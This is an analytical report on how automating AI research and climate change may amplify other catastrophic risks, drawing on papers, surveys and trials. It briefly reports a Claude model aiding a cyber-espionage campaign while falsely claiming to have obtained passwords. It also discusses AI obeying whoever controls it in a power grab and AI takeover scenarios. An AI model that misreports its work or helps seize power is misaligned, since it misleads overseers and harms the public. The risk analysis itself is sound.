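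GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others. The summary cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI systems were completing 26 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

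Anthropic describes this as work that its model Claude "leads". It measured its own research and used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledged in its September post. Companies have an interest in seeming advanced, and AI raters may be too generous to AI. The jump from 1 to 26 percent is too large for small rating errors to explain, but the increase is more certain than the exact level.

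The figure also gives little information about research speed. If 26 percent means 26 percent of working hours, and people can move freely to the remaining tasks, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup would be smaller if experiments or chips were already limiting researchers, and larger if Claude also helps with the work it does not lead.

Other measures have risen just as steeply. AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from single digits in January 2025, according to a Korean news site's report (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*). Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not necessarily mean better research, and a model could raise the line count by writing long-winded code.

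At OpenAI, the share of research computing used for coding by AI grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. An OpenAI chart highlighted by the software developer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures show how much the company values the agents, since it could have used the chips for something else, but they don't measure research output.

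People still make many of the important decisions. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reports that humans choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the data centres.

The results show less sign of acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports no sustained twofold acceleration. That month, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. AI could be doing far more of the work without speeding up progress much if the tasks people have handed over were not the ones holding progress back.

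### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so progress keeps its pace only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research output. That is about 15 percent more output per point.

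They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's own staff thought that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold, which would have required a gain of around tenfold. At 9 percent per point, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises research output by about half, but the next doubling requires research output to double. AI progress continues at its present pace because companies also keep adding chips and people.

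This is the best available evidence that the process is not yet running away, but it depends on very rough numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. An error in r could matter just as much in the other direction. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which the estimated 9 percent would exceed.

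The average also hides that the latest points on the index are probably worth more than the earlier ones, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The note for METR calls the calculation "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors go further, but they also make no prediction. They think automation could expand the workforce on the most advanced models from a few thousand people to the equivalent of millions, because companies can copy AI systems and run them side by side. According to GovAI, they regard the evidence that this could overcome diminishing returns as preliminary. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they also say limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow progress,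 and that the co-authors from AI companies signed in a personal capacity. Pachocki and Clark can see internal data that outsiders cannot, so their concern is worth taking seriously, but they also work for companies that benefit if people believe their systems are about to become far more powerful.

Forecasters were more cautious in an August 2025 METR study, which collected estimates of the chance that the pace of growth in effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) said 8 percent. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two questions differ, since a system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

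If the loop did become strong enough, people might not notice at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In its model, self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be rapid without it. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the industry as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single company has, and an auditor who checked each company separately would miss this.

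Ord argues that measurements from the past few years cannot settle whether growth will keep accelerating, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of capability nobody has reached. The measurements can still make continued acceleration seem more or less likely, especially if they show how r is changing and how short each round of improvement has become. Companies have most of the useful data, including how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share that goes to AI labour, the one input that has to replace people for the process to run away.

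## Tracing how climate change alters other risks

Even ordinary warming can make a war, a famine or an epidemic more likely through a chain of events. To judge such a chain, an analyst lists every step between the warming and the disaster and looks for evidence on each.

### Drawing a causal chain

Warming could contribute to civil war by causing heatwaves that reduce harvests and raise food prices. Climate scientists use weather records and physics to study how warming affects heatwaves, agronomists use yield statistics to study how heatwaves affect harvests, economists use market data to study how harvests affect prices, and political scientists use databases of violent events to study how prices affect civil war. The evidence tends to be weaker for the later steps, because heat damages maize in much the same way everywhere, while governments respond to price rises in different ways, including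 with subsidies or police.

The drawing also needs arrows for human responses that lower the risk. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues add "response" to hazard, exposure and vulnerability as a fourth component of risk, because a response can stop a chain of events or make it worse.

Some researchers compare temperatures directly with the number of wars, without studying the steps in between. This captures every route from climate to war, including those nobody has thought of, but it doesn't show which routes matter, so it's hard to know whether the result will hold in a hotter or richer world. Studying each step separately shows the mechanism, but errors in one step carry over to the next. A claim is well supported when both methods give similar answers.

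### Armed conflict

In 2009 the economist Marshall Burke and his colleagues concluded that warming raises the risk of civil war in Africa. A year later the political scientist Halvard Buhaug replied that climate was not to blame, and the two camps argued for most of the next decade.

Much of the dispute is about study design. Researchers have to decide how many deaths make a war, whether to count only outbreaks or every year of fighting, and what to hold constant. Poverty is especially hard to handle. If a hot year ruins farmers and ruined farmers join rebels, a study that compares only equally poor places removes the effect it is meant to measure. But if hot countries happen to be poor for other reasons, a study that ignores poverty will wrongly attribute to heat the wars that poverty caused. Comparing hot and cool years within the same country avoids part of the problem. It is less informative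 about a century of warming, though, because people can adapt to slow change, and slow change can also use up the savings that would carry them through one bad year.

With so many choices, researchers can also easily find effects that don't exist. If climate had no effect and a researcher tried 20 independent versions of an analysis, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one showed an effect.

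Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, tried to find out what the two camps agreed on. From about 65 candidates, they invited 12 leading scholars with different methods and past conclusions, and 11 accepted. In interviews of six to eight hours, each gave probabilities and explained how they might be wrong. The group then debated the results for two days, and members could revise their answers. Burke and Buhaug both took part. Two other members wrote in New Security Beat that they had been among the most vocal opponents.

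The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They ranked climate low among 16 causes, well behind poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of fighting. They were also less certain about climate's influence than about any other cause's.

On average, the experts thought climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 percent of conflicts to date. They gave a 13 percent chance that it would substantially raise the risk in a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, and 26 percent at 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 percent. Hendrix (2019), a member of the panel, described the change from 5 to 26 percent as a five-fold increase. This means climate would be about five times as likely to substantially raise the risk of conflict, not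 that there would be five times as many wars.

In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, the geographer Mike Hulme raises the more basic objection that the study blurs "climate" with "climate change". The 3 to 20 percent includes the effects of ordinary droughts and El Niño years, which would have happened without human greenhouse gas emissions, so it can't tell us how much warming has added. The figures for 2°C and 4°C are closer to what the test for a meta-risk needs, because they compare a warmer world with today's. But they assume that societies stay as they are now, with the same incomes and governments.

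The panel had low confidence in the mechanisms. A drought can make fighting more attractive to people who have lost their livelihood, but it can also leave them too busy finding food to fight, or lead neighbours to agree to share a well. The eleven scholars were judging the same disputed literature and added no new data. Their agreement that the effect is small but above zero is still informative, because it included people who had opposed each other in print. The study did not cover wars between states, which matter most for global catastrophe.

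### Food supply

A poor harvest in one region rarely causes a world shortage, because traders can bring grain from elsewhere. A shortage is more likely when harvests fail in the same year in several "breadbaskets", the regions that grow most of the world's staple crops.

Harvests in several farming regions can fail together because the jet stream, a band of fast wind high above the middle latitudes, sometimes settles into a pattern that brings extreme heat or rain to all of them at once. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* argues that climate and crop models underestimate this risk. According to the Food Security Portal, North America and Europe produce about 23 percent of the world's farm output, and their yields are strongly correlated, especially for wheat.

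Past data show a modest change. Gaupp, Hall and colleagues, in *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure*, combined regional harvest records with statistics on extreme weather and found that the risk of joint failure had risen for wheat, maize and soybeans but fallen for rice. *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* reports that, in data from 1961 to 2016, the chance of bad conditions in every maize breadbasket at once rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent a year, or from once in 125 years to once in 91.

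Projections are far more alarming. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* combined statistical models of maize yields with warming scenarios. The best-known result, which Kemp and colleagues repeat, is that the chance of the top four maize regions losing more than a tenth of their production is 7 percent a year at 2°C of warming and 86 percent at 4°C. (Kemp and colleagues say the four account for 87 percent of maize production, but that is their share of exports.)

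For all four to fall short together in 86 percent of years, each must fall short in at least 86 percent of years. That would be a lasting decline in yields, and farmers would be unlikely to keep planting the same maize through decades of it. The 86 percent is therefore better read as an estimate of what the heat would do to today's farming. A joint shortfall in 7 percent of years is closer to a true shock, because it would come about once in 14 years, which is too rare for farmers to plan around but still often enough to do harm.

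More recent work suggests that breadbaskets could be in trouble well below 4°C. *Harvests under pressure* (Neigenfind, 2025) reports a study by Leonard Borchert's team, which found that by 2100 at least three major maize regions would probably suffer extreme heat every other year at 1.5°C of warming, and perhaps every year at 2°C. These figures measure heat, not lost grain. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* ranks climate models by how often they project drought in breadbaskets at 2°C. It treats the few models with the most frequent drought as showing a possible future that averaging all the models would hide.

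The next link, from harvests to hunger, depends heavily on politics. None of the world food price crises of 2008, 2010–11 and 2022 came mainly from failed harvests in developing countries. The 2022 crisis followed disruption from the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Infectious disease

As the climate warms, wild mammals move towards cooler places and meet species they have never lived beside, which gives viruses a chance to jump between them. *Climate change 'already' raising risk of virus spread between mammals* (Dunne, 2022) describes how Colin Carlson, Gregory Albery and their colleagues modelled this for about 3,100 species. They first projected where each species could live in 2070 under several scenarios for emissions and land use. They then used a second model to estimate how likely each newly met pair was to share a virus.

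The result was more than 300,000 first encounters and at least 15,000 transmissions of a virus to a new species. Bats account for most of them because they can fly to new areas. *Rising spillover risk* (Kong, 2026) gives only 4,000 for what appears to be the same projection, so the count is rough.

The number of encounters hardly depended on emissions, passing 300,000 whether warming stayed below 2°C or went past 4°C. Through this channel, climate change appears to raise risk greatly compared with a world without warming, but 4°C of warming appears to raise it hardly more than 2°C does. Carlson and his colleagues concluded that cutting emissions would do little to prevent the mixing and that governments should watch wildlife for new diseases.

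A virus that moves from a bat to another mammal is still several steps from a pandemic. Kate Jones, an ecologist who was not involved, told Dunne that the species might not keep up with the changing climate, that many viruses would not be able to infect people, and that better health care could stop the first outbreaks.

Records of actual disease provide evidence for part of the later steps. *Climate sensitivity is widely but unevenly spread across zoonotic diseases* (Trebski, Gourlay et al., 2025) collected 852 measured relationships between weather and 53 diseases that people catch from animals, from 218 studies in 65 countries. Warmer or wetter conditions were associated with more disease 1.7 times as often as with less. The count was 194 to 82 for diseases spread by mosquitoes, ticks and other such carriers, and 157 to 120 for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

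This difference makes sense because a mosquito's body temperature follows that of the air, so up to a point, heat makes the mosquito breed faster and the virus inside it multiply faster. Beyond that point, heat kills the mosquito, but few of the studies checked for this reversal. Other diseases depend on local circumstances. For example, Puumala virus, which voles carry, does better after cold winters in western Europe and after mild ones in the far north.

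COVID-19 and influenza spread from person to person without insects. The evidence is therefore strongest for insect-borne diseases such as West Nile fever and weakest for those that spread between people, which are the most likely to cause a global catastrophe.

### Cooperation between states

Ord guessed that moderate warming might raise the largest existential risks by a tenth, because it strains governments and international bodies. Of the four channels, this one has the most at stake and has been measured the least.

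Kemp and colleagues mapped where the average annual temperature would exceed 29°C around 2070 under a scenario of fairly high emissions and population growth. About 30 million people live in such heat today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, and about 2 billion would by then. Many of the mapped places are in countries that already score badly on an index of fragile states, and some are capitals of nuclear powers. But the index describes governments as they are now, and Kemp and colleagues call it a rough proxy. The overlap also doesn't show that heat weakens a government.

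Mach's panel named weak states as one of the main causes of civil war, but thought that climate had seldom affected conflict through state weakness. But the panel's members expected the past to be a poor guide to the future, because severe warming could create problems that no institution yet exists to handle, such as very large migrations.

Export bans are the best-documented way that shortages damage cooperation. In 2008 India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, and the world price rose sharply although the harvest had been good. Each ban made sense for the country that imposed it but hurt importers. Trade later resumed, though, and nobody has shown that such disputes do lasting damage to cooperation on pandemics or nuclear weapons. Shortages have also led to agreements, which studies tend to miss when they choose places that have had wars.

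### Cooling the planet and having to stop

Governments might also respond to warming with stratospheric aerosol injection, which would create a new danger. Aircraft or balloons would spread particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This could cost as little as several billion dollars a year and start working quickly, according to *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013). But the particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. The carbon dioxide stays in the air, and if emissions continue, the amount of warming that the particles mask grows.

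If the injections stopped, that warming would arrive rapidly, an effect known as termination shock. Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which the temperature rises by about 2°C per decade until it reaches the level it would have had without the particles. They put this at ten times the rate of warming when they wrote.

Everybody would have a strong reason to continue the injections, so Baum and colleagues asked what could force them to stop. If one country runs the programme, a local war or a change of government might be enough, but others could take over and then phase the injections out slowly. If a broad coalition runs it, the collapse would have to be greater than either world war, since both left major industrial countries intact. A severe pandemic or a nuclear war might cause one. The survivors would then face a second disaster, farming without fuel, fertiliser or forecasts in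 a climate that changed every few years. They might not know what to plant or have the right seed.

Their rule for deciding whether to start compares two products. With slightly simplified notation, injection reduces the risk of permanently losing advanced civilisation if

P(R) × P(L given R) > P(D) × P(L given D)

Here R is ordinary climate change without injection, L is the permanent loss, and D is a double catastrophe in which humanity would have survived the first disaster if the second had not followed. Suppose R is nearly certain and has a 0.1 percent chance of causing L, while D has a 2 percent chance of happening over the same period. The two sides are equal if D has a 5 percent chance of causing L. If that chance is 10 percent, injection adds twice the risk it was meant to remove. Nobody knows even roughly how likely D is to cause L, and the rule leaves out any effect of a cooler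 climate on the chance of war or collapse.

*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* notes that the likelihood of such a stop is disputed. Sceptics point out that the first disaster would have to fall within a narrow range, severe enough to ground every suitable aircraft and balloon in the world for months, yet mild enough for civilisation to survive it. Baum and colleagues themselves suggest spreading the equipment over many countries, using fewer particles and cutting emissions at the same time, all of which would weaken the link between the first disaster and the second. *A Fate Worse Than Warming* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) studies the same problem. According to Kemp and colleagues' summary of that work, the typical outcome with injection may be better than the warming it offsets, but the worst outcomes could be worse.

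### Whether the indirect routes add up to a catastrophe

*Climate Endgame* makes the broadest case that climate change could kill a large part of humanity, relying mainly on indirect effects. Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern. The first is that changes of climate played a part in the fall of earlier societies and in mass extinctions. The other three concern effects on other risks. Warming could set off a war or an epidemic, strain food supplies, economies and governments until they fail together, or leave people less able to recover from an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. They call this reduced ability to recover a "latent risk" because it does no harm until the other disaster comes.

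The paper adds that researchers have hardly studied extreme outcomes or knock-on effects such as famine and conflict. Only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health discussed them. The paper is a research agenda and does not estimate how much of the total risk is indirect.

One objection is that a long chain of unlikely steps is very unlikely as a whole. The table applies this to one chain, comparing 3°C of warming with 1.5°C. All the figures are invented.

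| Step | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Extra chance this century of a severe harvest failure in several breadbaskets | 40 points |
| Exporters respond with bans that cause a world food crisis | 50% |
| The crisis leads to a military confrontation between nuclear powers | 5% |
| The confrontation becomes a nuclear war | 5% |
| The war kills at least a tenth of humanity | 30% |

The product is 0.015 percent, or about one in 6,700. On these figures the objection is right, although the result is still 30 times the chance of a large asteroid impact.

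This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If every figure in the table were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 32, and the true value could be as low as 0.0005 percent or as high as 0.48 percent. Harvests can also fail more than once. If warming caused four extra failures in the century, the risk would be about 0.15 percent, or 0.6 percent if repeated crises also doubled the chances of confrontation and of war. Governments might instead learn from the crises and build up grain reserves. If that reduced the chance of damaging bans from 50 to 10 percent, four failures would add only 0.03 percent.

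But Kemp and colleagues' argument does not depend on any particular chain. Suppose the chance of nuclear war this century is 10 percent, in line with some of the estimates quoted earlier, and that warming raises it by a twentieth, to 10.5 percent, through all the quarrels over food, water, migrants and money. If such a war has a 30 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, warming adds 0.15 percentage points to the risk of that many deaths, ten times as much as the single chain in the table.

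The result then depends on the figure of one twentieth, which nobody has measured. Multiplying the probabilities of the links in a causal chain can show that a single catastrophe scenario is unlikely, but it doesn't address the claim that warming puts a little strain on everything. That claim needs its own evidence, and Mach's panel, the best source on conflict, did not look at wars between states. The evidence that climate change worsens hunger, insect-borne disease and civil war is much better than the evidence that it contributes much to global catastrophe.

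### What would show that the effect is overstated

The claim that climate change adds to the risk of war would be most damaged by a finding that hot years only bring forward wars that would have happened anyway. Mach and colleagues list this as an open question. A study could settle part of it by following the same regions for a decade after each hot year, including those that stayed peaceful, and counting all the wars under a definition fixed in advance.

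For food, the test is a year of extreme heat in several breadbaskets. If total harvests held up because farmers had changed crops or planting dates, or if harvests fell but stocks and open trade kept prices steady, the chain of effects would stop at an early step. For disease, biologists could sample animals where species have recently begun to mix. If these animals shared no more viruses than animals where the same species had always lived apart, the modelled encounters would matter much less than one would expect from the headline number.

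Climate change's effect on cooperation between countries is harder to test, but government records provide some evidence. If exporting countries kept selling abroad through the next few shortages, and countries with shrinking rivers signed more water-sharing agreements than they broke, the assumed strain on cooperation would look too large.

The total harm from a risk can fall even if climate change makes that risk worse. Famines killed far fewer people in recent decades than in the first half of the 20th century, despite warming, because countries grew richer and relief improved. Deaths might have fallen further without the warming, so it is more useful to compare places that grew equally rich but warmed by different amounts.

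## Tracing how self-improving AI alters other risks

Climate change affects other risks mainly through heat, water and harvests. AI affects them by changing what people can do, so the same advance can make one danger worse and another milder. Rapid self-improvement could also hasten many dangers at once, leaving governments less time to deal with them.

### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 20 of whom named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewers found "meta risk concern" in 18 transcripts. One participant said automated research "just speeds up other threat models". In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in only six, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns.

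The team invited 182 people, whom it found through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, conference workshops, contacts and recommendations. The sample was therefore not random, and people who take the subject seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Eleven of the 25 participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

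The wording of the interview may also have raised the count of 18. One question asked whether participants saw ways automated AI research would end up "significantly amplifying other risks". Some people who agreed might never have raised the idea unprompted. The first author developed the themes alone, and no one else checked the coding.

The participants were talking about other AI risks, such as misuse or loss of control, not about famine or bank failures. The study is good evidence that many people close to the work think of automated AI research as a meta-risk, but it can't show how much any particular risk would change.

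### Biological weapons

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that an engineered disease could be worse, and that rapid technological progress would reduce the skill and money needed to make one.

The largest public trial of whether AI gives beginners laboratory skills found no clear effect on the main outcome. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and gave the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks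 in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of those without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and they took about six days less. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

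The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users can spot mistakes and ask better questions, so AI may help a biologist more than a beginner.

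Models have improved a good deal since the summer of 2025, which is a reason to expect a larger effect today. But the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even those who succeeded were far from being able to make a weapon. The trial is best read as evidence that a high score on a biology test does not translate directly into laboratory skill.

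### Cyberattacks

AI can search software for security flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. If both sides have equally good AI, the software's maker has an advantage because it can search for flaws before releasing the program.

Many software flaws stay unfixed long after someone finds them. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Hospitals and power companies often run old equipment that is hard to update, so AI that finds flaws faster could help their attackers more than it helps them defend themselves.

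Records of real attacks that used AI don't show how much the AI added. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that failed. We don't know how many break-ins the hackers would have managed without Claude, because there was no comparison group like the one in the biology trial.

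*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes the first-order effects of AI from second-order effects, which are unintended consequences of the first. For example, automation might cause mass unemployment, which might then cause political instability. Cyberattacks could have especially broad second-order effects because nearly every other defence depends on computers. An attack that disabled hospital records during an epidemic would make the epidemic deadlier, and one that disabled a country's early-warning system could lead its leaders to fear a nuclear attack.

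### Nuclear war

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without controlling any weapons. Nuclear powers hold back from attacking one another partly because the victim could strike back. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a country that uses rapid technological progress to build a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation, so that it could attack without fear. A rival that saw this coming might attack before the defence was ready. A leading power that expected a rival to overtake it might also fight while it was still ahead.

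These dangers depend on what leaders expect. A government might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to build a decisive weapon, so some of the added risk could appear before self-improving AI exists, or even if nobody ever builds it. But a first strike would mean accepting a near-certain catastrophe now to avoid a possible defeat later. Large defence systems also take years to build and test, which gives rivals time to find ways around them. Nobody has estimated the net effect of these considerations.

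AI might also make a nuclear war more destructive. If AI and robots could run factories and build new ones, industry might grow so much that countries could afford far larger arsenals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter but that much larger ones could. Their view of today's arsenals conflicts with the estimate that smoke from a nuclear war could starve up to 5 billion people. If that estimate is right for today's weapons, they could already do most of the possible harm, and larger arsenals would add less.

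### Concentration of power

A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them may refuse an order. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI systems in these jobs would obey whoever controlled them, which would remove this check on power.

The danger of people using AI to seize power could come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself. People who already run a government or a company have money, authority and staff, so the AI they used would not need to be as capable as an AI acting alone.

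Self-improvement could add to the danger by widening the gap between the leader and everyone else. One researcher in the interview study thought that the first group to automate AI research might gain permanent control over the future of AI. Others doubted that a company could keep its lead, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries independently. This disagreement is important because a lead of three months might be too short for a takeover, while three years might be enough.

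A government with that much power could reduce other risks or make them worse. It might shut down dangerous laboratories and prevent wars within its territory. But if its leader made a serious mistake, such as ignoring an epidemic, nobody could overrule the decision.

### Risks that AI could lower

The best example in medicine so far is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories, at the usual pace of experiments, would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. Experiments give finer detail, however, and knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug. Companies must still test the drug on people, which AI cannot speed up nearly as much. During a fast epidemic, this delay could matter more than the time saved in designing the drug.

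Better forecasts could help governments prepare for many kinds of disaster, but only if leaders act on them. In early 2025, expert forecasters still did better than the best AI models. AI may also help people correct false beliefs. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. AI may also be able to persuade people to adopt false beliefs.

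AI could make clean energy cheaper by helping to design better materials and factories. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total installed capacity, so three doublings cut the price roughly in half. AI and robots that built panels faster would make those doublings happen sooner. Cheap solar power would reduce future emissions, but it would not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

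Waste heat also sets a distant limit on power production. If fusion plants ever produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees, even without any greenhouse gases.

The most speculative benefit is cooperation. Countries sometimes fail to reach an agreement because they would have to reveal secrets to negotiate it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could study both sides' secrets, propose a deal and then delete everything else. AI could also help inspectors check that countries were obeying a ban on biological weapons. Each government would first have to trust that the system was not working for the other side.

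### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask us to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Less than a year would pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

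Their case that AI could really cause such a speed-up uses a growth model of the kind that Charles Jones introduced, in which A is the level of technology and S is the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = constant × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

The exponent of 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Dividing by A^2.4 reflects Jones's assumption that ideas get harder to find. Making progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as much research effort (21.5^0.75 is roughly 10). To keep up that pace for a decade, research effort also has to grow by 40 percent a year, ten times today's 4 percent, which multiplies it by another 29. In total, effort has to rise about 620-fold.

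In one scenario, described as conservative, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it matches that of all humans, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The world would then make more than 300 years' worth of progress in ten years.

The weak point is the assumption that thinking can replace experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that model, the ten-million-fold increase makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear". Their main reply is that fields such as mathematics and computer science need few experiments and could supply much of the progress.

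That reply defends the claim about average progress, but the risks depend on which fields speed up. New weapons, drugs and power plants all need physical testing. If most of the century's progress came in mathematics and software, cyberattacks would change much sooner than biological weapons or nuclear arsenals, and fewer dangers would arrive together than the phrase suggests.

Dangers that arrive close together can be a problem even if no single one gets worse. Suppose new technologies make ten major treaties necessary, and each takes five years to negotiate. If the treaties were spread over a century, governments would be working on one about half the time. If all ten became necessary within a decade, governments would have about five under way at a time, relying on the same diplomats and the same few experts. Whether this raises the total risk or only brings it forward depends on how the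 risks are spread over time.

### Institutions that cannot keep up

Technological progress can speed up while elections, court cases and human learning do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a century in which technology advances at its usual pace, but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Their example of a slow institution is the US Food and Drug Administration. In 2020, its advisers met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If the world moved ten times as fast, a month's delay would be like a ten-month delay today.

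The COVID-19 pandemic also showed that institutions can adapt. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but governments approved COVID-19 vaccines in under a year because they let companies overlap steps and paid for factories in advance. AI could shorten other steps by drafting rules, checking evidence or finding errors. But some delays exist for good reasons. A notice period gives outsiders time to object, and a drug trial has to last long enough for side effects to appear.

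Secrecy would make adaptation harder. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use. A company with limited chips might earn more by using them for research than by selling access to its models, and selling access would help its competitors. If companies kept their best models private, regulators would be making rules for the models they could see while companies used better ones. Other interviewees thought companies would have to release their models because they need revenue and investors.

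### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive risk is a catastrophe caused by a single event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, which is how people often imagine an AI catastrophe. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society over time until some event sets off an irreversible collapse.

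A decisive catastrophe starts with one extremely capable system that can reach almost everything and quickly gains more control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary systems each harm only part of society, but the damage from one makes the damage from others harder to repair.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have made people distrust the news, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Hackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments busy with their own emergencies fail to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

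The scenario explains how the parts could interact, but it doesn't show how much the earlier damage matters, because blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society. In a better illustration, a smaller shock that today's world could easily absorb would cause a collapse in the weakened world of 2040.

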